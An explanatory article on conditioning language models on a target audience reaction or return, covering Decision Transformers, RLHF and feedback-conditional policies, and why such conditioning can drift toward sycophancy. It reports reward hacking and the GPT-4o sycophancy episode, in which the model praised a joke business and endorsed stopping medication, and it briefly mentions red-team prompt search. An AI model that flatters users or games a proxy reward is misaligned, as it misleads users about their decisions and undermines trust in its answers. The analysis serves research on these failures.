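# Conditioning language models on predicted audience reaction and the risk of persuasion

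## How a wanted reaction can steer what a model writes

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Its users and developers can steer it by stating the reaction its answer should get, such as acceptance, thanks, a purchase or a changed opinion. This is called reaction-conditioned generation, and the stated reaction is the target reaction. The idea comes from decision transformers and similar models, which take a desired score as an input and produce behaviour that fits it.

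Suppose a user asks a model whether their business plan for a café is sound, and the developer has added a line before the question telling the model that the user will accept the answer. The plan's forecast sales are too low to cover the rent. The model could follow the instruction by writing a better answer, one that identifies the problem, shows the calculation and suggests a smaller site, clearly enough that the user can check it and agree. It could also write a more pleasing answer that praises the concept and leaves out the rent. The user might thank the model for either answer, so both are consistent with the developer's line.

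The pessimistic argument about targeting a reaction is that people often accept pleasing answers more readily than true ones, so a system aimed at acceptance will drift toward sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and at worst toward manipulation (influence that bypasses or misleads a person's own judgement). This argument rests on claims about people and models that may hold for one audience but not for another.

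### Conditioning

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes this as a product with one factor for each token (a word or part of a word), where each factor depends on the tokens before it:

P(text) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Given the start of a text, such as the café question, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible continuations. Some are candid reviews, some are compliments, and a few are unrelated web text. Running the model samples one of them.

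To condition on something is to restrict attention to the cases where it holds. Take 100 answers that the model might give about the café, 80 of them candid and 20 flattering, and suppose the user would accept 40 of the candid ones and 18 of the flattering ones. Throw out every answer the user would reject. That leaves 58, of which 18 flatter, so flattery has gone from 20 per cent to 31. Now change the user to someone who signs the lease tomorrow and has an accountant at the table. This user would accept 64 of the candid answers and 8 of the flattering ones, and flattery drops to 11 per cent. Bayes' rule is the same sum in one line:

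P(answer | accepted) = P(answer) × P(accepted | answer) ÷ P(accepted)

The figures are invented, but the same calculation applies generally. Conditioning multiplies each answer's original probability by its chance of acceptance, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. This does not inherently favor flattery. The result depends on the audience and on what the model would have written without conditioning.

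Adding a line such as "the user will accept this" to a prompt carries out this calculation only loosely, because the model continues the text based on what tended to accompany such words in training. The model also needs a workable idea of how users react. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tests for this by having the model write the user's next message after its own answer, then checking whether that message is a plausible reaction to the answer. Developers can also train the link between reactions and answers directly, as they do with feedback-conditional policies, which are models that learn to write an answer matching a given piece of feedback.

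### Turning reactions into a score

Most developers bring human reactions into a model through training. They need a reward, a number that is higher for better answers, but nobody can write a formula for the reward on a question like the café one. Lambert describes three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which avoids the need for a formula. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score high.

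The usual reward model turns scores into predicted choices with a formula known as Bradley–Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When answers A and B have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either. When A scores one point higher, people pick it about 73 per cent of the time, and when it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. The scores are based on which answers people picked. If people tended to pick the confident answer over the correct one, the reward model will score confidence above correctness, and its scores will accurately predict their choices.

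RLHF no longer dominates training as it did when ChatGPT appeared. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert lists it as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. No program can check advice about a café, so human reactions still matter a great deal for advice.

Pure reward-seeking ruins a language model. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that it makes the model's output collapse into a degenerate distribution, with the variety gone. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this training. The charge is the KL penalty:

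objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability ÷ reference probability) over the answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the new model favours answers that the reference model almost never gave. The number β sets the price. Lambert derives the distribution that scores best on this objective:

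new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Like Bayes' rule, this formula multiplies the original probability of an answer by a factor. If reward ÷ β equals the logarithm of the chance that the user accepts, the factor equals that chance and the two formulas coincide. More generally, Korbak and Perez note that reward training with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update of the original model. So conditioning on acceptance and training for it can target the same distribution, and an argument about one method applies, at least in theory, to the other. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping the training early, once the model has moved a set distance.

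Best-of-N selection needs no further training of the language model. The model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques that spend extra computation on a single query. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the method is close to the best possible for winning head-to-head comparisons against another answer, but falls short when the aim is the highest average reward. The head-to-head result partly explains why such a crude method remains popular.

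### The stand-in and the thing wanted

All of these methods optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from the true objective. This mismatch can go unnoticed at first, because early in training a high proxy score usually goes with real quality. Reward hacking begins when further optimisation moves the model toward answers that score higher on the proxy but are lower in quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

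*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example in which a model can give three answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true quality and a superficial appeal, and the proxy reward is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent appeal.

| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Superficial appeal | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
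| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks reliable when checked on ordinary output, because 98 per cent of the time the model gives one of the first two answers, which the proxy ranks correctly. Best-of-N selection with ten draws raises average true quality from 0.74 to 0.81. With a hundred draws, it falls to 0.47, because the third answer appears in 87 per cent of such batches and is selected whenever it appears. Weakening the KL penalty has a similar effect. At β = 0.1 the third answer's share grows only from 2 to 4 per cent, but at β = 0.005 it reaches 69 per cent.

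Something like this happened with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in trials seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI went with their reaction over that of some expert testers, who thought its behaviour felt slightly off. When one user pitched a gag business selling literal "shit on a stick", the model called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions the same pitch and a report that the model had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

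The episode is limited evidence against thumbs-up data because OpenAI changed several things at once. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company still calls the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### To be understood, to be useful, to be accepted

People routinely predict how others will react to what they say, and much of this is harmless. For example, a writer might guess that a café owner won't know the word "margin" and explain it so that the owner understands. The writer wants the owner to end up with an accurate belief.

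A speaker who wants to be useful also considers what the listener will do. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes a cooperative speaker who chooses words that lead the listener to better actions through better-informed beliefs. With the café owner, such a speaker might skip nine true remarks about the menu and talk about the rent.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, built a model that revises its answers using predicted reactions. It drafts an answer, predicts the user's reply, and keeps revising until the predicted reply sounds satisfied or it runs out of attempts. If it lacks information that only the user has, it can ask for it instead. On competition mathematics problems it got 79.6 per cent right, against 74.1 per cent for a model trained by the same reinforcement learning method without these additions. Training rewarded the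 model for solving the task, with a small penalty for taking up the user's time. The model used predicted satisfaction only to decide when to stop revising. A second language model with reference information about each task simulated the users, which made them harder to please with a wrong answer than most people would be.

When the aim is to be accepted, a remark is scored by the reaction it gets. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise account of the difference between informing and pleasing. It models a speaker who must comment on a friend's poem. A remark's informational value is how well it lets the friend guess the speaker's real opinion. Its social value is how good a poem the remark implies. In the simplest form of the model, social value does not depend on the actual poem, so "amazing" always scores highest. If the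 poem is amazing, the same word serves both goals, which conflict only when the truth is unwelcome. Speakers in the model also want to come across as both honest and kind, which makes them more likely to choose indirect remarks such as "it wasn't terrible".

Aiming to be useful doesn't guarantee honesty either. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated a game with nine objects that vary in shape and colour. Each shape and colour has a value hidden from the listener, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. The listener sees three objects and picks one. The speaker knows all the values and may send one message, such as "green is worth 2", which can be false. A speaker that aimed only at accurate beliefs always told the truth, and the listener earned 0.54 points a round. A speaker that aimed at the listener's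 earnings told the truth 36 per cent of the time, and the listener earned 1.28. This speaker exaggerated. If a circle was the best object on offer, for instance, it reported that circles were worth 2 when they were worth 1. But the listener kept the false belief, and the same messages earned only 0.52 across all the other possible sets of objects.

Another speaker chose the best object in advance and sent the message most likely to make the listener take it. It told the truth 33 per cent of the time, and its listener did worse on both counts than the earnings-based speaker's. Sumers and colleagues then had the speakers consider all nine objects at once. The earnings-based speaker became truthful 53 per cent of the time, and its messages now earned 0.95 across the possible sets. A version that always sent its best message was always truthful, while the same version of the speaker that chose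 an object in advance was still truthful only half the time. No people took part, and the simulated listeners believed everything, so the percentages mean little outside the game. The comparison is still informative because both speakers were designed to help the listener do well, and the one that chose the listener's response in advance remained less truthful.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a plain instruction can move a real model from one aim to another. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, they fitted the politeness model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In their scenarios, someone who has baked a cake asks how it tasted. The language model is given the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight descriptions. When the prompt told the models to make the baker feel good rather than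 give informative feedback, choices in every model family shifted toward the social goal. The shifts were larger than those Yoon and colleagues found in people asked to adopt the same goals.

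## Conditioning on a score

Return-conditioned generation explicitly trains a model to associate behaviour with scores, whereas an instruction in a prompt relies on associations the model already has. Developers label recorded behaviour with the score it earned, train a model to reproduce the behaviour given that score, and then enter the score they want. The method was first used in games and simulated robots, where a program computes the score, and was later applied to text. Its best-known weakness is that a high score can result from luck, which matters a great deal when the score is a person's reaction.

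### Rewards as commands

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. The system repeatedly observes a state, such as the picture on a game's screen, takes an action and receives a reward. The whole sequence is a trajectory, and its total reward is the return. Conventional systems learn to predict how much reward each action will bring, then favour the actions with the highest predicted reward. Upside-down reinforcement learning, proposed in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019), reverses this. The system is given the desired reward as a command, "get so much reward within so much time", and learns which actions to take in response.

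The training examples come from the system's own past. Suppose it collected 7 points between its 20th step and its 50th. Its action at step 20 then becomes the correct response to the command "get 7 points in 30 steps" in that situation, even if it was acting at random. Every pair of steps yields such an example, so a run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) reports the first experiments, and according to Schmidhuber, even a pilot version beat conventional algorithms on some hard problems.

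Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, brought the idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT models. Their system learned only from recorded trajectories, with no trial and error of its own. They rewrote each trajectory as a sequence with three entries per step:

return-to-go₁, state₁, action₁, return-to-go₂, state₂, action₂, …

The return-to-go is the reward still to come. Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with the search for the shortest route through a network of points, where the reward is −1 for each step until the goal is reached. Suppose one recorded walk goes from A through B and C to the goal. With the return-to-go written before each move, it becomes: −3, at A, go to B; −2, at B, go to C; −1, at C, go to the goal. Another walk goes from A to D and lasts seven moves in all, so it begins "−7, at A, go to D".

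In training, the model reads a sequence up to some state and predicts the action that came next, much as a language model predicts the next word. At use, the operator enters a starting state and a desired return. If the operator requests −3 at A, the model moves to B, because that move was paired with a return of −3 in the training records. The move has a reward of −1, so the program subtracts this from the requested return, −3 − (−1) = −2, and the model chooses its next move from B with −2 as the target. After training only on random walks, the model could produce the shortest routes.

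The results attracted attention because a simple method performed comparably to specialised ones. Chen and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on 1 per cent of another system's recorded play at four Atari games. They compared it mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), then a leading conventional method for learning from records. The Decision Transformer did better at Breakout and Seaquest, slightly worse at Pong and far worse at Qbert, where it scored 15 to CQL's 104 on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. Across nine tests with simulated running and hopping robots, it averaged 75 to CQL's 64, where 100 is the level of an expert system.

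Some of the tasks gave a reward only at the end, like a conversation that ends with the user saying thanks or buying something. In Key-to-Door, the player passes through three rooms and earns a reward at the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. Trained on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 95 per cent of the time and CQL 13 per cent. CQL has to pass credit for the outcome backwards one step at a time, while the return-to-go attaches the outcome to every earlier action at once.

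Imitating the successful Key-to-Door trajectories worked equally well. To test more widely what the score adds, Chen and colleagues trained models to copy only the best-scoring records. Copying the top 10 per cent averaged 57 with plentiful robot data, against 56 for the Decision Transformer, but with the scarce Atari data it scored 29 at Breakout, against the Decision Transformer's 268. So when good examples are few, a model gains from training on poor ones too, provided that they are labelled as poor.

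The transformer may matter less than the score. *Reinforcement learning via supervised learning*, a later method, uses a small ordinary network that takes only the current state and a desired return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this method matches the Decision Transformer on most of the robot tasks. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) found that the model needs only the current return-to-go, and that feeding it the whole history harms its performance.

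Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a model trained this way would do with unlimited data:

P(action | state, return) = P(action | state) × P(return | state, action) ÷ P(return | state)

This is Bayes' rule again, with a return in place of the café owner's acceptance. *Learning from Failures* (2026) derives the version for a plain success or failure, the same calculation as in the café example. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses conditioning on success as a way to improve on the recorded behaviour. Only the success rate improves. In the café example, conditioning raises acceptance from 58 to 62 per cent but also makes flattery more common.

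### Ratings placed before text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the recipe to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They split documents into sentences, and code into lines, and had a program score each piece. They put a marker meaning "good" before every piece that scored above a threshold and a marker meaning "bad" before the rest. The model learned to predict the markers along with the text. To get acceptable output, the researchers started each new text with the "good" marker, which serves the same purpose as the high return in a Decision Transformer.

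They tried this on three tasks. The first was to avoid offensive language, which a toxic-comment classifier scored. The second was to avoid leaking personal information such as email addresses and card numbers, which a detection program counted. The third was to write Python code that follows the language's official style guide. Despite the paper's title, the scores came from programs that stood in for people. The models were small even for their time, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

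The average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with the markers. Conditional training also gave the best overall trade-off between clean output and general ability among the five methods compared. The model with markers could learn about language from the bad passages without imitating them. Filtering, which discards badly scored documents and so resembles copying only the best trajectories, also produced clean output, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. Filtering did better than conditional training on a test of working code.

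A model that saw ratings throughout pretraining did better on personal information than one that saw them only in the second half, scoring 0.0013 against 0.0018. Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search for prompts that would bring out bad behaviour. The model that saw ratings from the start took ten rounds of this search to do as badly on personal information as the other model did after one. But the attacks kept getting more effective, with no sign of levelling off after ten rounds.

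One reason for caution is that the same programs supplied the ratings and judged the results. A toxic sentence that the toxicity classifier missed would count as clean in both. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a later paper on conditional pretraining, uses a stricter kind of test. An attacking system learns phrases that make a chosen concept less prominent in the reply when added to the end of a prompt. It gets no reward if the reply is empty, a bare refusal or too garbled, so it cannot succeed merely by breaking the model.

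### Luck

A toxicity classifier gives the same sentence the same score every time. But most rewards also depend on events outside the system's control, and conditioning on a good result can then go wrong. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a game that offers three options. The first always gives 1 point. The second gives 1 point half the time and takes away 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is a worse gamble and never gives exactly 1 point.

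The records come from a player who chose at random. In 300 rounds, this player takes each option about 100 times. The rounds that ended with exactly 1 point include all 100 safe choices and about 50 lucky gambles. A model asked for 1 point imitates those 150 rounds, so it gambles one time in three, and its average result is

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

The model could have scored 1 point every time. The 50 rounds in which the same gamble lost 6 points have a different label, so they don't affect what the model does when asked for 1. More data would not help, since the proportions would stay the same. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on the game, its best average was −0.02, while CQL earned the full point. They saw the same problem in a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle with random new tiles. The return-conditioned model won about 60 per cent of its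 games and did no better with 5 million frames of recorded play than with 250,000.

Asking for a high score can even make a model perform worse than the player it learned from. In a numerical version of an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a safe action always scores 0.9, while a risky one scores 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. The recorded player chose between them by coin toss and averaged 0.5. Only the risky action has ever scored 1, so a model asked for 1 takes it every time and averages 0.1. If asked for 0.9, the model would take the safe action and score 0.9.

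Something similar could happen with an audience. Suppose a careful answer reliably gets a thank-you, while a joke gets a "love" emoji from one reader in ten and annoys the others. A model asked for the emoji would tell the joke, although most readers would prefer the careful answer.

Schmidhuber had already warned about systems "misled by a few lucky past experiences", and suggested using expected rewards as commands when outcomes are random. Paster and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve a goal if and only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no extra information about how the environment responded along the way. An action's average return meets this condition because it is the same whether a particular gamble won or lost, but earning 1 point does not, because it reveals that any gamble taken must have paid off.

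Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories by what the player did rather than by luck. It labels each trajectory with its group's average return and trains on those labels. ESPER earned the full point in the gambling game and could win 2048 about 80 per cent of the time. But it must first learn how the environment behaves, and Paster and colleagues expect it may fail where that is too hard. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) conditions on advantage, which is how much better an action does than expected from that situation. Advantage varies less than the raw return, because part of the return reflects a good or bad starting position.

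### When the method works

Luck is a minor problem in environments that respond predictably. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average result can fall short of the request:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response to an action, α is the smallest chance, across starting states, of seeing the requested return in the records, and H is the number of steps. Each step pays between 0 and 1, and the program must subtract rewards from the request as it goes. The guarantee is weaker when the requested return is rare in the records, because rare successes are more likely to be flukes. With a single step and ε at 1 per cent, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half the recorded trajectories earned the requested return. If only one in a hundred did, the limit is 1.02, which is more than the largest possible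 reward and so guarantees nothing.

If the environment is deterministic, the shortfall is zero for any return that the records contain for every starting state. The model can then achieve the best possible behaviour if someone knows what return to ask for. The starting state can still be random, as long as the model can see it.

Even when the requested score is well chosen, conditioning on it may not produce the best action if outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the good action succeeds nine times in ten, but the recorded player took it only a tenth of the time and otherwise took an action that succeeds one time in ten. Each action then produces successes in 9 per cent of all rounds, so a model conditioned on success picks each half the time and succeeds in 50 per cent of rounds. That is better than the player's 18 per cent but well below the 90 per cent it would get by always taking the good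 action. The model's choices still depend on how often each action appears in the records. Similarly, if a reference model rarely gives frank advice, conditioning it on user acceptance may still produce little of it, even if frank advice is what users accept most.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return conditioning has problems in predictable environments too. It generally cannot join the good half of one trajectory to the good half of another. In one of their examples, the data required grows tenfold with every two extra steps because whole trajectories with a high return are rare. Conventional methods did better on most of the benchmark datasets in the study. Return conditioning did well where the recorded behaviour was already good but not optimal, as in a set of human demonstrations with a simulated hand and pen.

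### Easily pleased users

Paster and colleagues name conversation as one of the everyday tasks where outcomes are uncertain, either inherently or because the system cannot observe everything that matters. The system often cannot observe how easily a user is pleased, so a user may have accepted an answer because it was good or because they accept any answer.

Suppose a company has 200 logged conversations in which its staff answered customers' questions. Half the customers accept anything. The staff knew many of the customers and took more care with the demanding ones. The figures are invented:

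| Answer | Accepted by easily pleased customers | Accepted by demanding customers | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 64 of 100 |
| Hasty | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 91 of 100 |

Hasty answers were accepted more often, although no group of customers prefers them, because they mostly went to people who would have accepted anything. A model given only the questions and answers, and conditioned on acceptance, will raise the share of hasty answers from 50 per cent to 59 per cent. The customer's temperament affects the result here in the same way as luck does in the gamble.

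Labelling each type of answer with its average acceptance, as ESPER does with returns, would not solve this, because the averages also favour hasty answers, at 91 per cent against 64 per cent for careful ones. Assigning the answers at random would help, because each type would then reach the same mix of customers. Acceptance would be 80 per cent for careful answers and 55 per cent for hasty ones, and conditioning would raise the careful share to 59 per cent.

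Showing the model the type of customer would also help, because the customer would then be a starting state it can observe. For demanding customers, 54 of the 55 accepted answers were careful, so the model would nearly always take care. Easily pleased customers accept everything, so their acceptance contains no information about quality. Conditioning on it would change nothing, and nine in ten answers to them would still be hasty. Having many such customers also weakens the signal from everyone else. If they made up 90 per cent of customers, conditioning on acceptance would raise the careful share only from 50 per cent to 51, even if answers were assigned at random.

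In a longer conversation, the model might also misjudge the person it is talking to. Easily pleased customers are half of those in the table but account for 100 of the 155 accepted conversations, or 65 per cent. A model that learns how accepted conversations unfold is learning from unusually agreeable people. It might skip a question about the café's rent because nobody in those conversations minded the omission. Acceptance fails the condition that Paster and colleagues set for a reliable goal, because knowing that the user will accept changes what one should expect the user to say next. However, their experiments used games, so the size of the effect with real users is still unknown.

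A model can drift towards poor answers even when no user prefers falsehoods and every user likes good answers at least as much as poor ones, because the records do not include which users were easy to please.

### Requested and achieved returns

The examples so far assume that a model responds to the number it receives. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by varying the requested return and measuring the return the model achieved. The achieved return rose with the requested return on every task, and the two matched almost exactly on Pong and two of the simulated robots (HalfCheetah and Walker).

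Yang and Zhang's *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. They tested several versions of the Decision Transformer on requested scores 100 points apart, averaging 30 runs for each, and found a significant gap between the requested and actual scores. On HalfCheetah, where the earlier match had been very close, the actual score barely changed with the request. The choice of records may explain some of the difference, since Chen and colleagues used recordings of a system that was still learning, which probably contain a wide range of scores for a model to tell apart. Either way, a model's accepting a desired score as input is no evidence that it uses the score.

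Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-Align DT, adds a critic, a second network that estimates the return an action will lead to. During training they move the requested return up or down at random, and penalise the model whenever the critic's estimate moves the opposite way. The model's results then follow the requested return much more closely. They could make the simulated cheetah run at different speeds by changing only the requested return, with no further training on that task.

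Users often request returns higher than any in the training data. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of Decision Transformers generally set the opening request above the highest return that is theoretically possible, to push the model towards its best behaviour. Requests beyond the data sometimes succeed. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues got higher scores than any in the dataset by asking for them. But there is no general guarantee that this will work. If no trajectory earned the requested return, the formula for the model's behaviour divides zero by zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the network still produces an action, but the training objective doesn't determine which one.

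A model conditioned on a warmer user reaction than any in its logs might extrapolate from whatever trend it had found between answers and reactions. Its answer might be exceptionally clear if warmer reactions in the logs went with clearer explanations, or exceptionally flattering if they went with compliments.

Q-Align DT makes the results of extreme requests more predictable. Yang and Zhang prove that as the requested score grows without limit, the model's choice approaches the action that the critic rates highest, assuming that the records cover every possible action. But conditioning then amounts to maximising the critic's rating, which weakens the case that conditioning is safer than maximising. Any mistake in the critic's ratings also directly affects the model's choice.

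Even a model that follows its requests perfectly can satisfy them in more than one way. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *DT-JEPA* that very different futures can share nearly the same return, so a return is an ambiguous description of what should happen. They train a model to predict a richer summary of the future from what has happened so far, and use that summary instead of the return to guide its actions. If one café owner thanks the model for spotting the rent problem and another thanks it for a compliment, both reactions would score 1. Written feedback such as "thanks, I hadn't thought about the rent" would distinguish the two.

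## Conditioning on what the user will say

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) condition a model on the words of a review rather than on a score. In their example, a review that calls an answer redundant but correct and one that calls it compact but full of typos might both become a score of 0.8.

Developers can condition a model on a user's reaction in three ways. They can write a prompt that presents the desired reaction as the expected one, which requires no further training. They can train a model on pairs of answers and comments and then enter the comment they want, much as the operator of a Decision Transformer enters a desired return. They can also wait for the user's actual reply and train the model on how that reply would have changed its answer.

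### Stating the reaction in a prompt

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a story one segment at a time, with a target reader reaction in each prompt. A small model trained on human-written stories first predicts how suspenseful or funny a reader would find the next segment, on a scale from 0 to 100. This number is the target in the prompt for a larger model, such as GPT-5.5. The larger model writes six versions of the segment, a third model estimates how a reader would respond to each, and the system keeps the version whose estimate is closest to the target.

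To see what the prompt contributed, the researchers also ran the suspense task without showing GPT-5.5 the target, so that only the selection step used it. Stating the target gave a closer match to the human stories than selection alone, so telling a current model what reaction is wanted can change what it writes. This is not fully reliable, and Li and colleagues added the selection step because models "may not strictly follow" such a request. Drawing more versions improved the match further.

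Conditioning on a reaction can mean aiming for a weak one, as this system often does. Without guidance, the models tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment of a stand-up routine, whereas human comedians alternate between setting up a joke and delivering it. To copy the human pattern, the system has to deliberately target low humour scores as well as high ones.

The reader in these experiments was a language model, GPT-5.4-mini. Li and colleagues checked its judgements by asking people which of two continuations better matched the human original. The pairs were the easier cases, in which the model's scores for the two continuations differed by more than 20 points. The majority of five people agreed with the model on 82.5 per cent of the suspense pairs and 72.2 per cent of the humour pairs.

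### Feedback-conditional policies

Luo and colleagues train a feedback-conditional policy, which writes answers to match a given comment, rather than relying on a prompt alone. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model.

Let x be the question, y an answer and c a comment. The reference model writes the answer with probability π_ref(y | x), and the commenter then responds with probability p(c | x, y). Bayes' rule, with any comment in place of the café owner's acceptance, gives the policy that Luo and colleagues want to train:

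π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × p(c | x, y)

The symbol ∝ leaves out the divisor P(c | x), which is the same for every answer.

A model cannot sample from this formula directly, because it writes one token at a time and the commenter responds only to finished answers. Developers instead collect many questions, answers and comments, then train the model to predict each answer from its question and comment. With enough data, the best possible predictor is the formula above, at least for comments that occur in the data.

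In the first of two stages, the offline stage, Luo and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-base, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The model wrote eight answers to each of a large set of mathematics problems. For each problem that had both right and wrong answers, the researchers kept one of each and had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comment on both. They then trained Qwen on these answers, with each answer's comment placed before the problem and enclosed between two special markers. They kept the wrong answers because a wrong answer paired with a harsh comment is a correct example of what draws a harsh comment.

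The online stage is a loop:

1. The program draws a favourable comment from a pool collected earlier and places it before a problem.
2. The model writes four answers aimed at that comment.
3. GPT-5-nano reads each answer and writes a fresh comment.
4. The model trains on each answer again, this time paired with the comment it actually received.

Suppose the program prompts the model for a "correct and clear" answer and the model gets the problem wrong. The new comment criticises the answer, so it becomes an example of an answer that gets criticised. The model gradually learns where its attempts to get praise fail.

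Pure praise can be rare on hard problems. Luo and colleagues expect the model's knowledge of language to help, because a model that has seen "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" may respond sensibly to "correct and fast". They compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing after seeing bananas and surfers only in separate pictures. The result depends on how the model generalises, because the formula does not determine what should happen for a comment that never occurred, just as it does not for a requested return that no trajectory achieved.

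### Praise and condemnation

Luo and colleagues used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, to test whether the model responds to the comment it receives. They also gave the same comments to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model. For this version, the prompt simply stated that the answer "should be expected to get the following critique".

| Comment given in advance | Accuracy, feedback-conditional policy | Answers containing code, feedback-conditional policy | Accuracy, ordinary instruction-tuned model |
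|---|---|---|---|
| Full praise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 76.2% |
| Full condemnation | 17.1% | 55.6% | 77.4% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 77.5% |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 76.6% |

The comment mostly made the feedback-conditional policy worse. The base model scored 63.8 per cent before this training, and praise added about 5 points while condemnation removed about 47. In theory, praise should help much more. If the commenter praises every right answer and no wrong one, the formula gives wrong answers a probability of zero. Luo and colleagues prove that accuracy would then be 100 per cent, provided that the reference model sometimes gets the problem right. The trained model falls far short because knowing that its answer will be judged correct does not identify the correct answer.

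A comment about style is easier to satisfy. The share of answers containing code rose from 23 per cent when the comment was full praise to 74 per cent when it mentioned superfluous code. This could matter for advice, because a model asked to earn the comment "accurate and encouraging" can write something encouraging even if it cannot work out what is accurate.

The ordinary instruction-tuned model scored between 76.2 and 77.5 per cent regardless of the comment, and did slightly better with condemnation than with praise. It never used code, even when the comment referred to code. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its training, which they say used only verified good answers. Adding "the user will accept this" to a prompt may therefore neither improve a model's answers nor make them more flattering.

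But mathematics is a narrow test of such prompts. A competition problem has one right answer whoever is reading, and instruction-tuned models have had extensive training in finding it. When asked about a café, a model has to decide what to mention and how bluntly to put it. In the cake experiment by Murthy and colleagues, a direct instruction to make the baker feel good clearly shifted the models' choices, and stating a suspense score changed what GPT-5.5 wrote. So a prompt that has no effect on a model's mathematics might still change how candid it is. The mathematics result also comes from one small model and one wording.

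Luo and colleagues then compared their policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. GRPO draws several answers to a question, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GPT-5-nano supplied both the scores for GRPO and the comments for the feedback-conditional policy. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 38.7 per cent for the feedback-conditional policy and 38.4 per cent for GRPO, up from 27.0 per cent for the base model. On three tests of general reasoning, the policy averaged 47.8 per cent, against 47.5 per cent for the best score-based method.

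Most of the improvement in mathematics came from the online loop. After the offline stage alone, the policy averaged 28.8 per cent, less than the 30.4 per cent achieved by training on the right answers. The direction of training also matters. When the researchers trained the same base model to write the comment given the answer, instead of the answer given the comment, its average fell to 9.1 per cent.

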